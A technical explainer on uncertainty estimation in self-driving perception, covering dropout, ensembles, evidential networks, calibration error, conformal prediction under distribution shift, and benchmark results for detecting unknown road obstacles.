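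Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at every training step, which prevents the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. Normally all units are active in operation. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on and running the same image through the network repeatedly. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani justified this by showing that dropout approximates averaging over the many sets of weights that are compatible with the training data. However, the spread also depends on the share of units switched off, which the engineer chooses. Landgraf and colleagues used 20%, and Beemelmanns and colleagues used 30%.

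Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the deep ensemble in 2017. It consists of several networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights. Training tends to make the members give similar answers on familiar inputs, but their answers may diverge on unfamiliar ones. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) applies both deep ensembles and dropout to medical images. It cites an argument by Fort and colleagues that ensembles generally do better than dropout because their members' predictions are less alike.

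Ten dropout passes take about ten times as much computation as one pass. An ensemble of ten models takes the same computation to run, and also needs ten times the training and memory of a single model. Landgraf and colleagues used a less demanding variant, a sub-ensemble, in which ten output stages share one encoder, the large first part of the network that extracts features from the image. If the encoder loses a detail of the image, none of the ten stages receives it, so their outputs cannot differ over that detail.

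In object detection, each pass or ensemble member produces its own list of boxes, so software must also work out which boxes refer to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues grouped nearby boxes of the same class, averaged each group, and dropped any box that had no partner. An object that only one of six members detects therefore disappears from the output, even though it is the clearest case of the members disagreeing about whether an object exists.

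### Counting evidence

An evidential network aims to capture epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. Sensoy and colleagues introduced the approach for classification in 2018. The network outputs an amount of evidence *e* ≥ 0, rather than a probability, for each of *C* classes. The probability of a class is then (*e* + 1)/*S*, where *S* is the sum of *e* + 1 over all classes, and the uncertainty is *C*/*S*.

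| Evidence for "pedestrian" | Evidence for "cyclist" | Probability of "pedestrian" | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 95% | 0.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |

The last two rows separate the coin toss from the guess about a Swahili word. Both give 50%, but only the guess is made without evidence.

An evidential network learns during training to output amounts of evidence rather than counting anything, and no training image shows it what to output for objects that are missing from the training set. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* cites a finding by Durasov and colleagues that the standard training formula does not carry over directly to detectors. Images contain so much more background than objects that the network ends up underconfident about the objects it detects correctly.

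### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

When several predictions are available, engineers can divide their uncertainty into two parts with the help of entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

measured in nats. It is 0 if one class has probability 1, and reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely, which for two classes is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The average of the members' own entropies is the aleatory part, and the remainder, called mutual information, measures disagreement:

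disagreement = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction).

For two ensemble members and the classes "pedestrian" and "cyclist", this gives:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Members' own entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

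The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in the first two rows, so the total uncertainty is the same. In the first row, the members' predictions conflict, which suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the answer and that more data might help. In the second row, every member predicts about (0.5, 0.5), which suggests that the image is ambiguous and that a better sensor might help more than additional images.

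The third row could be a clearly visible pedestrian, or a scooter rider if neither member has learned about scooters and both treat an upright person as a pedestrian. The members share training data and a list of classes, so they can easily make the same mistake, and the calculated uncertainty of either sort is then almost zero. Even where the members differ, the two parts may not work as separate signals, since Kirchhof and colleagues reported very high correlations between them.

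The same approach works for positions, where the total variance is the average of the members' predicted variances plus the variance of their position estimates. If two members put a car at 20 and 21 meters, each with a standard deviation of 1 meter, the total variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 square meters, which gives a standard deviation of 1.12 meters. The disagreement alone would give a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, because it omits the scatter that both members predict.

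### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the detections to which it gives a confidence of 70%, 70% should be correct. To measure this, testers sort detections into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin. Here is an example with 1,000 detections:

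| Average confidence | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 400 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07. The detector is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the bottom one, and both gaps add to the ECE.

Calibration error depends on what counts as a correct detection. Beemelmanns and colleagues accept a box if its center is within 2 meters of the center of a real object. By that rule, their uncorrected camera detector had a calibration error of 8.6%. The error rose to 27.2% under a stricter rule that gives full credit only to a perfectly placed box and half credit to one that is a meter off. A planner that treats a confidence of 90% as 90% certainty about an object's position would be badly wrong.

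The expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on how many low-confidence boxes the testers include. Suppose a detector outputs 9,000 boxes with a confidence of 1%, of which 1% are correct, and 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 90%, of which 75% are correct. The ECE is only 1.5%, but the high-confidence boxes, which a car would act on, are wrong 2.5 times as often as their confidence implies. Beemelmanns and colleagues therefore average their results over twelve minimum confidence levels, from 5% to 60%.

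### Calibrated on average, wrong at night

Suppose a detector assigns 80% confidence to each of 1,000 detections, and 800 of them are correct. Its ECE is zero. But if 747 of 900 daytime detections were correct and only 53 of 100 at night, then nearly half of the night detections were wrong, rather than the fifth that 80% confidence implies. The ECE is still zero because it pools the day and night detections. The same would happen if the 900 objects were close to the car and the 100 far away.

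Temperature scaling with a single constant cannot correct overconfidence at night without also lowering the confidence of daytime detections. Engineers could choose a separate constant for each condition, but they would need enough labeled data from each. If 53 of 100 night detections are correct, for example, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 43% to 63%.

A detector can even remain calibrated at night while it misses most of the people in front of it. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 street images taken on clear days. They then tested them, without further training, on real images from another dataset, taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. They used the detectors' ordinary confidence scores. For YOLO11m, a fast detector that processes the image in one step, the results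 were:

| | Clear day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Share of "pedestrian" boxes that are correct | 75% | 74% |
| Share of pedestrians found | 55% | 36% |
| Average precision over four classes | 68% | 32% |

Average precision more than halved at night, while the expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly. Mahin and colleagues interpret the low error as a sign that the detector's confidence remains reliable in poor visibility. That is true of the boxes the detector outputs, but ECE covers only those boxes, so a missed pedestrian does not affect it. A planner also needs an estimate of how many objects the detector may have missed.

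Other detectors in the study had the opposite problem. Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, kept the largest share of its clear-weather precision, but its calibration error was 20% on clear days and 28% in rain. DETR's calibration error was 44% on clear days and 58% at night, but it performed poorly even in clear weather, so these figures may reflect its training more than its design. A detector can stay accurate in bad weather and still report unreliable confidence, or the reverse, so testers have to measure both.

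### Estimators in rain and fog

Landgraf and colleagues compared four estimators with a plain network on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. They trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and tested on its ordinary images and on versions with synthetic rain and fog. In the table, "augmented copies" means running the network on flipped and rescaled copies of the image and comparing the results.

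| Method | Time per image | ECE, ordinary | ECE, rain | ECE, fog | Errors flagged, ordinary | Errors flagged, rain | Errors flagged, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 59 ms | 0.95% | 5.09% | 3.09% | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Augmented copies | 203 ms | 1.76% | 0.84% | 7.46% | 81% | 84% | 77% |
| Dropout, ten passes | 656 ms | 1.30% | 5.33% | 5.67% | 80% | 78% | 81% |
| Sub-ensemble of ten | 315 ms | 0.65% | 7.07% | 4.82% | 92% | 83% | 89% |
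| Evidential | 73 ms | 4.97% | 12.24% | 14.26% | 51% | 75% | 67% |

The methods' calibration ranking in one kind of weather does not hold in another. The sub-ensemble has the lowest calibration error on ordinary images, so a developer who had only those images would choose it, but its error in rain and fog is higher than the plain network's. Augmented copies are the best calibrated in rain but the second worst in fog.

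The sub-ensemble is better at locating errors. In fog, 89% of the pixels it misclassified had an uncertainty above the threshold, compared with 80% for the plain network. However, the threshold was the median uncertainty in each image, so about half of all pixels were above it, and random numbers would have flagged about 50% of the errors. The evidential network's 51% on ordinary images is therefore barely above chance. A car also could not treat half of every image as suspect, so a practical system would need a higher threshold and would catch fewer errors.

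The times are for an NVIDIA A100, a powerful data-center chip. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 0.8 meters in the 59 milliseconds the plain network takes and 8.8 meters in the time the ten dropout passes take. Dropout was the slowest method and was worse calibrated than the plain network in all three conditions.

*U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering 39 configurations of dropout, augmented copies, earlier video frames and combinations of these. It uses three network designs and two driving datasets, one real and one simulated, and also tests networks trained on one dataset on images from the other. No method was best throughout. Some gave double-digit percentage improvements over a plain network at recognizing images with unfamiliar objects, but one outlier was 100% worse at calibration. When networks were tested on the other dataset, performance collapsed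 in absolute terms, even where a method still beat the plain network.

Using earlier frames worked especially well for detecting unfamiliar objects, but Smith and Ferrie attribute this partly to their set-up. They had added the objects only to the current frame, so the objects stood out when it was compared with earlier ones. On a real road, a mattress in the lane would usually be visible in the earlier frames too. They suggest that developers start with a plain network, in an application that is not safety-critical, before moving to anything more complex.

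Full ensembles are not reliably better calibrated than single networks. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) tested an ensemble of four separately trained networks on MUAD, a driving dataset. The ensemble segmented the images more accurately than the other methods but was less well calibrated than a single network. Averaging the networks' predictions tends to lower confidence, which improves calibration if the networks are overconfident and worsens it if they are not.

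### Estimators for three-dimensional boxes

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, a dataset of city driving. They converted the stated spread of each position into intervals that should contain the true value a given percentage of the time, then checked how often the intervals did. If the 80% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time, the gap at that level is 20 points. The miscalibration area is the average gap over all levels from 0 to 100%. It would be 50% if the intervals never contained the true value.

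| Miscalibration area | Camera, position | Camera, size | Lidar, position | Lidar, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Ensemble of six | 28.9% | 38.1% | 23.1% | 39.3% |
| Dropout, six passes | 35.9% | 42.1% | 31.6% | 40.4% |

The method that needed the least computation performed best by a wide margin. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ensembles and dropout to the grouping of boxes, which easily merges neighboring objects such as traffic cones. The comparison also put these two methods at a disadvantage by calculating their spread only from differences between the merged boxes. This omits the error that all members share, so the intervals are likely to be too narrow. Adding each member's predicted variance might have narrowed the gap. The result is therefore strong evidence against using disagreement alone to estimate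 position error, but weaker evidence against ensembles in general.

They compared these three methods only on normal data. To test the single-pass methods in bad conditions, they simulated disturbances in the sensor data. For the camera, the miscalibration area of the predicted position variance rose only from 4.4% to 5.1%, averaged over snow, fog, motion blur, darkness and excessive brightness. For the lidar, it rose from 4.7% to 6.4%. These figures include only boxes within 2 meters of a real object, so they leave out missed objects and the largest errors.

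Confidence scores degraded more under the disturbances. Beemelmanns and colleagues corrected them separately for each class with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from the stated confidence to how often the model is actually correct. This reduced the camera's calibration error from 8.6% to 3.0% on normal data. Under the disturbances, the corrected error was 7.4%, compared with an average of 13.0% without correction. Excessive brightness, the closest of these conditions to a low sun, gave the highest corrected error at 9.1%, while fog gave 5.9%. Also adjusting for how closely an object resembles the training data reduced the corrected error only slightly further, to 7.2%.

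Moving to a new city hurt the calibration of the detector's position estimates more than simulated weather did. In another test, the camera detector was trained on scenes from Boston and tested in Singapore. Even after correction, the miscalibration area for position was 8.6%, compared with 3.8% under the simulated disturbances. The Boston detector had less training data, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a manufacturer that checks its error bars only in simulated fog could miss a larger calibration problem when the system is used in a new city.

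Uncertainty estimates can improve detection of nearby objects but worsen it for distant ones. *Hyperdimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Uncertainty Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles Perception* (2025) tested detectors that give less weight to sensor features with high uncertainty. For objects more than 75 meters away, all of them lost much of their accuracy, especially in rain. The original detector, which lacks this weighting, did better because it could still predict objects from weak features. Distant objects produce weak and uncertain signals, so a system that suppresses such signals may miss the objects.

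### When all the models agree that nothing is there

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied how disagreement between detectors develops as a car approaches a stop sign. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, they ran five off-the-shelf detectors in about 2,000 simulated scenarios with different weather, light and obstructions. They used the standard deviation of the five detectors' confidence scores as a rough substitute for uncertainty. They also required the average confidence to reach 75% before the car came within its stopping distance, which is 25.55 meters at 30 miles per hour on a dry road.

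Fog and the height of the sun were the weather settings that mattered most. With glare from a low sun and a sign whose colors and texture had been altered, the average confidence was about 40% at the stopping distance. It rose to 82% at 19.55 meters, fell back to 40% at 16.55 meters and became reliably high only at about 8 meters. In clear weather, when a parked ambulance hid part of an ordinary sign, the average confidence was near zero at the stopping distance and exceeded 75% only within 13.55 meters.

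In another test, a real car approached a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 10 miles per hour, the average confidence was above 75% from about 28 meters, then dropped from 85% to 15% at about 10 meters before recovering. The spread of confidence values widened sharply during the drop, so this disagreement could have served as a warning.

At 25 miles per hour there was no such warning. The stopping distance was about 19 meters, and until the vehicle was that close, all five detectors gave the sign a score of zero, with almost no spread. The average score passed 75% only at about 13 meters. The detectors may have agreed partly because Vassilev and colleagues set every score below 20% to zero, which would have hidden a weak detection by any one model. The same score may also mean different things for different models, since the five include YOLO and DETR detectors, whose calibration differed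 widely in Mahin and colleagues' tests.

Vassilev and colleagues regard a low average with a narrow spread as an important indication that the whole system is failing. Testers can use this indication because they know where the stop sign is. In operation, the five detectors would produce the same zeros on a road without a stop sign. The car could use a stored map to predict where stop signs should be, but the map may not include temporary signs at construction sites or the stop arm of a school bus.

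## Unfamiliar inputs and the limits of guarantees

Unlike the estimators described so far, conformal prediction comes with a proof that its numbers are right. It turns the output of any model, good or bad, into a set of answers that contains the truth at least a chosen share of the time. The proof assumes that new inputs resemble old ones, so engineers also build detectors meant to flag inputs that don't.

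### From scores to a coverage guarantee

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out the most common version, split conformal prediction, in four steps:

1. Train a model on one part of the data and choose a score for how badly an answer fits an input. For classes, the score can be 1 minus the model's probability for that class. For distances, it can be the gap between the answer and the model's estimate.
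2. Take *n* labeled cases that the model did not train on, and compute the score of the correct answer in each.
3. Sort these scores and use the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where α is the permitted error rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With 999 calibration cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, because 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. If that score is 0.85, the software outputs every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a dark shape given 60% for "pedestrian", 30% for "cyclist" and 10% for "post", the output is "pedestrian or cyclist". For distances, if the 900th smallest error is 1.4 meters, the output is the estimate plus or minus 1.4 meters.

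The theorem states that the set *C*(*X*) for a new input *X* contains the correct answer *Y* with probability

*P*(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, prove conformal prediction's coverage guarantee by counting ranks. If a new case comes from the same source as 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% probability of landing in the first 900, in which case the output includes the correct answer.

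The proof does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model has larger errors on the calibration cases, so the threshold rises and the sets grow. The guarantee still holds if the set for an object is "a pedestrian, a cyclist, a truck or a post", but a set that broad is of little use to a car.

The probability is also averaged over random draws of the calibration cases. With any particular set of 999 cases, the true coverage will usually lie between about 88% and 92%. Stricter targets need more cases. If α is smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), the formula in step 3 gives a rank beyond the end of the list, and the only valid output is the set of all possible answers. An informative guarantee with an error rate of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 labeled cases, for much the same reason that demonstrating a low death rate requires hundreds of millions of miles.

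### An average over all conditions

The guarantee holds on average over everything the system encounters. Suppose that 5% of cases are night scenes and that the sets contain the truth in only 40% of them. Coverage of 92.6% in the other scenes is enough to meet the target:

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.926 ≈ 0.90.

The theorem holds even though the system is wrong more often than right at night. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes this marginal coverage from conditional coverage, which would require 90% coverage for every individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can achieve conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. No street scene repeats exactly, so nobody can count how often the sets are right for a particular scene.

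Engineers can get a guarantee for each of a few large groups by calibrating each group separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (Fu and Chen, 2026) does this for hazards in simulated traffic, with separate thresholds for hidden objects, obstacles, collisions and interactions with other road users. Each threshold is then based on a smaller sample. If 50 of the 999 calibration cases are night scenes, the true coverage of a threshold based on those 50 could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Engineers must also identify the groups in advance. If the system fails on wet nights with oncoming headlights, calibrating separately for night scenes in general won't fix that.

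### New cases unlike the old ones

The rank argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. The scenes a car encounters in an open environment do not come from one fixed source, because seasons change, the company enters new cities, and manufacturers release new vehicles.

In the night example, if the share of night scenes rises from 5% to 30% in winter and nothing else changes, overall coverage falls from the guaranteed 90% to 77%. New kinds of objects cause a different failure. If "scooter rider" is not on the list of classes, no set of listed classes contains the right answer for a scooter rider, whatever the threshold.

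Experiments confirm that coverage drops. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated an image classifier on clean photographs and tested it on photographs with added noise, motion blur or fog. Coverage fell below the 90% target in all three cases, and fell further as the disturbance grew. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the test data mixed 26 kinds of images in varying proportions, and the standard method missed its target for some of the mixtures.

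A shift can also make the sets too large. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) used slow traffic, below 5 meters per second, to calibrate predictions of where vehicles would go, then tested them on faster traffic. Coverage was 99.8% instead of 90%, because fast vehicles mostly drive straight and are easier to predict. The same work reports 90.9% coverage for pedestrians in five scenes that the model had not trained on, but it used half the data from each scene to recalibrate the threshold, which weakens the result as evidence of robustness. The result shows that conformal prediction works in a new place once someone has collected labeled data there.

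### Repairs and their conditions

One repair is to give the calibration cases different weights. If night scenes make up 5% of the calibration data but 30% of winter driving, each night case counts six times and each daytime case about 0.74 times. The weighted threshold then fits the winter mix. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this idea with a guarantee that covers every shift whose weights belong to a family chosen in advance and stay below a fixed limit. But weighting can't help with a condition that is missing from the calibration data, such as snow when a company has no recordings of it.

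Other methods prepare for the worst shift up to a preset limit. In the experiment with noise, blur and fog, they kept coverage higher than the standard method did, but their sets were larger, and every fixed limit eventually proved too small as the images got worse. The engineer therefore has to know beforehand how bad conditions such as fog will be. In the experiment with 26 kinds of images, preparing for the worst case met the coverage target for every kind but gave far more coverage than required, which also meant larger sets.

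Online adjustment does not require a forecast of how conditions will shift. The software widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. With steps of 0.09 meters up and 0.01 meters down, the changes balance when 10% of the outputs are misses, so the long-run miss rate stays near the 10% target even as conditions change. However, this does not protect the car at the moment of change. If sudden fog means that the margin should be 2.3 meters instead of 1.4, the software will reach that margin only after at least ten misses.

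To correct its uncertainty estimates, a perception system needs to detect its own errors. A car can check a prediction of a cyclist's movement by observing where the cyclist went a few seconds later, but it has no such check for a pedestrian it never detects. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, propose that roadside sensors record the true paths of road users and send them to passing cars, but have not yet tested this.

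### When the robot's own movements cause the shift

A system can change its own inputs. A robot that uses calibrated obstacle boxes takes different paths from one that uses uncalibrated boxes, so it views the obstacles from other positions, and the calibration no longer applies. *Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for a four-legged robot that crosses rooms full of chairs.

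They calibrate on whole rooms rather than single images. In each of 400 simulated rooms, they place the robot at 400 fixed positions, run an off-the-shelf detector and compare its boxes with the real chairs. The room's score is the smallest margin that must be added to every side of every box for the boxes to cover all visible chairs from all 400 positions. Chairs the detector misses also affect the score, because a neighboring box must grow until it covers them. The score is a worst case over the positions, so it does not matter which of them the robot later visits.

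Mei and colleagues allowed an error in up to 15% of rooms and chose the threshold so that this limit holds with 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration rooms. The resulting margin was 0.75 meters. Averaging errors over positions, instead of taking the worst, gave a margin of 0.05 meters.

Boxes that large would block most paths through a room. The robot therefore keeps a map that marks a spot as occupied only if every box prediction so far has covered it. Each new viewpoint shrinks the occupied area, and after a few steps the robot can usually get through.

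| | Calibrated for the worst position | Calibrated for the average position |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 30 real rooms, 0.4 m/s | 10% | 50% |
| Collisions in 15 real rooms, 1.5 m/s | 20% | 67% |
| Goal reached at 1.5 m/s | 53% | 33% |

In simulation, the robot with the worst-case margin had no collisions in 100 new rooms. The tests in real rooms are good evidence that this margin works better than the average margin, but there were too few of them to confirm the 15% limit. Three collisions in 30 rooms are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 27%. The 20% collision rate at higher speed does not refute the limit either, since a robot with a true rate of 15% would have at least three collisions in 15 rooms about 40% of the time.

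The guarantee removes the shift that the robot causes, but it still assumes that new rooms come from the same source as the calibration rooms. It also requires obstacles to stand still. Once the robot has marked a spot as free, the map never marks it as occupied again, so a person who walked into that spot would not appear on it. An error rate of 15% per room is far too high for a car, and even guaranteeing at most one error in 10,000 rooms would take at least 9,999 calibration rooms.

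A large margin can keep the robot from reaching its goal. When the chairs stood at random angles, boxes aligned with the walls fitted them badly, and the margin grew to 1.10 meters. Mei and colleagues then replaced the boxes with a model that predicts whether each point on the floor is occupied. With this model, the robot reached its goal much more often and stayed within the limit.

### Scores for unfamiliarity

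If a guarantee fails on unfamiliar inputs, the system should at least notice them. An out-of-distribution detector gives each image, or each pixel, a score for how unfamiliar it is, and raises an alarm above a threshold. Besides scores based on low confidence, there are several ways to compute it:

- **Distance.** A neural network turns each part of an image into a list of numbers, called features. The score is the distance from these features to those of the training images.
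- **Density.** A second model learns how common each combination of features is in ordinary street scenes. Rare combinations get a high score.
- **Reconstruction.** Software that has learned to redraw ordinary streets redraws the current image. Wherever the copy differs a lot from the original, something unusual may be present.
- **Practice outliers.** Developers paste unrelated objects into street images and train the detector to mark them.

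Real obstacles may look different from the practice outliers used to train a detector. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) trained detectors on everyday objects from a photo collection and tested them on real boxes and pallets in the road. They compared a standard training method with one that also accounts for the detector's uncertainty. The second method had its largest advantage on the boxes and pallets, which suggests that the standard method had fitted the detector too closely to its training objects.

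Some changes are visible only across many images. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) compares the statistics of a batch of recent inputs with those of the training data and uses the difference to estimate an expected error rate. In one simulated driving example, the comparison needed 120 to 140 samples to be reliable. This kind of monitor can detect that camera images have been blurred all morning, but it does not help when a mattress appears in the lane.

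Lowering the threshold of any such detector catches more unknown objects but also causes more false alarms, such as on shadows and patches of new asphalt. The false-alarm figures below are therefore all for thresholds that catch 95% of the pixels on unknown objects.

### Current results on road-anomaly tests

Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, hold the best published result for obstacles on the road in SegmentMeIfYouCan, the benchmark of unexpected objects described earlier. Their method computes a density score from the features of DINOv3, a large image model that its developers trained without labels. A second pretrained model, SAM 3, then divides the image into objects, so that all pixels of an object share one score. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, list results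 for older methods on the same benchmark:

| Method | Obstacles: average precision | Obstacles: ordinary pixels flagged | Anomalies anywhere: average precision | Anomalies anywhere: ordinary pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.1% | 77% | 17.7% | 91% |
| Dropout | 4.9% | 50% | 28.9% | 70% |
| Softmax confidence | 15.7% | 17% | 28.0% | 72% |
| Distance in feature space | 20.9% | 13% | 20.0% | 87% |
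| UNO (practice outliers) | 93.2% | 0.2% | 96.3% | 2.0% |
| SAFe (density) | 95.5% | 0.04% | 95.9% | 4.1% |

Ensembles and dropout, which are meant to measure a model's lack of knowledge, did worse on obstacles than the plain confidence score. They are therefore the wrong methods for finding unknown objects.

The high scores at the bottom of the table depend heavily on the detector being at home. Delić and colleagues also used ISSU, a larger benchmark with its own training images. They tested each method twice on the same images, once after training on ISSU and once after training on Cityscapes, a different collection of street scenes. These are the shares of ordinary pixels flagged in the static part of the test:

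| Method | Obstacles, trained on ISSU | Obstacles, trained on Cityscapes | Anomalies, trained on ISSU | Anomalies, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 1.2% | 90.8% | 3.0% | 92.9% |
| RbA | 1.7% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 80.7% |
| PixOOD | 4.3% | 5.1% | 39.4% | 73.7% |
| SAFe | 1.5% | 1.7% | 17.7% | 16.9% |

A detector that flagged pixels at random would have to flag 95% of the ordinary ones to catch 95% of the unusual ones. UNO, the best method for anomalies on the first benchmark, had to flag almost as many after training on another dataset, so it marked nearly everything in a new city as anomalous. SAFe flagged about as many ordinary pixels as before, but when detecting anomalies it still flagged a sixth of them. Its average precision for anomalies fell from 59% to 32%, well below the 56% that UNO reached after training on Cityscapes.

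Per-pixel scores also overstate how well detectors perform, because large objects contribute more pixels than small ones. Another benchmark requires detectors to identify each unknown object separately. On road obstacles, SAFe's average precision was 67% when a predicted region had to overlap the real object by at least half, and 42% when averaged over stricter requirements. Both are the best results so far.

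### False alarms at 25 frames per second

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny on a benchmark can be too high for driving. Suppose a car's camera records 25 frames per second, as in one of the video datasets that Varghese and colleagues used, and a detector raises an alarm in 95% of frames that show an unknown obstacle and in 0.1% of ordinary frames. Suppose also that the car meets such an obstacle once every 100 hours of driving and that each one stays in view for four seconds.

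| In 100 hours | Frames | Frames with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown obstacle in view | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary road | 9 million | 9,000 |

Only about 1% of the detector's alarms are real. If its false-alarm rate were a hundred times lower, about half of its alarms would still be false. Braking hard at every alarm would endanger the people in the car behind, but ignoring most alarms would defeat the purpose of the detector.

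Having the software wait until an alarm has lasted several frames may not remove false alarms. Five in a row would almost never happen if false alarms were independent from one frame to the next, but Varghese and colleagues found that they come from things that stay in view, such as manhole covers, lane markings, shadows and the car's own hood. If each of these causes 30 alarms in a row, the 9,000 frames amount to 300 separate incidents, or three an hour. Each lasts over a second, so waiting for five frames removes none of them.

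### Why no detector works for every novelty

Engineers can bound the false-alarm rate with the conformal method. They take 999 ordinary images and use the 990th smallest unfamiliarity score as the threshold. At most 1% of new ordinary images from the same source will then raise an alarm. No such method exists for missed novelties, because engineers can't collect a sample of objects they haven't thought of.

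Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that, without restrictions on the ordinary and novel distributions, no learner trained only on ordinary examples can reliably sort a mixture of ordinary and novel inputs. Suppose the training images include no scooter riders. Scooter riders might be ordinary but not yet recorded by the camera, or they might be a novelty that the detector should flag. The training images are the same in both cases, so the detector gives the same answer in both, and in one of them the answer is wrong.

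Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the task is not always possible even when ordinary and novel inputs never overlap and the learner may collect as many examples as it likes before it stops. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many borders between the two kinds of input.

Stronger assumptions help. If every novelty lies at least some known distance from all ordinary inputs, a detector can flag any input farther than this distance from every training example. This rule never misses a novelty, and its false alarms disappear as the examples fill the ordinary region. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results if the probabilities vary smoothly across inputs.

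These results guarantee less for a car than they seem to. The number of examples needed to fill a region grows exponentially with the number of features. If each feature is divided into ten steps, two features make 100 cells and 20 features make 10²⁰. The assumption may also be false for the features in use. For example, a scooter rider can be clearly new to a traffic planner but have almost the same features as a pedestrian, in which case the rule does not flag the rider as unfamiliar.

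The theorems concern the worst case, and conditions on real streets may be less difficult. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also prove impossibility theorems but add that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties. A manufacturer that relies on this is making an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and has to defend that assumption for the streets where its cars will drive.

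### What physical structure, redundancy and pretrained models add

Supporters of these detectors can reply that a car needs to find things it might hit, which have physical properties in common, and not recognize every conceivable novelty. Varghese and colleagues built a detector on this idea. SAM 2, a pretrained segmentation model, marks the road, and any patch within it that the model does not confidently label as road becomes a candidate. A second pretrained model estimates depth from the same image, and the software discards any candidate level with the surrounding road as a marking or a manhole cover.

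Varghese and colleagues used both published models without further training for this task. On road obstacles, the detector reached an average precision of 51%, compared with 31% for the best of the older uncertainty-based methods, and flagged 3.8% of ordinary pixels. For anomalies anywhere in the scene, its average precision was only 15%, worse than plain softmax confidence, because it detects only obstacles on the road and would miss a deer on the verge.

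The depth check helped less than one might expect. On one video dataset, it raised a score that combines detecting whole objects and avoiding false alarms from 23% to 34%, but on another only from 48.9% to 49.6%. It also discards flat hazards such as oil spills. Varghese and colleagues consider these less dangerous than objects that stick out, which is reasonable for most debris but not for a sheet of ice or an open manhole that the depth model fails to detect as a hole.

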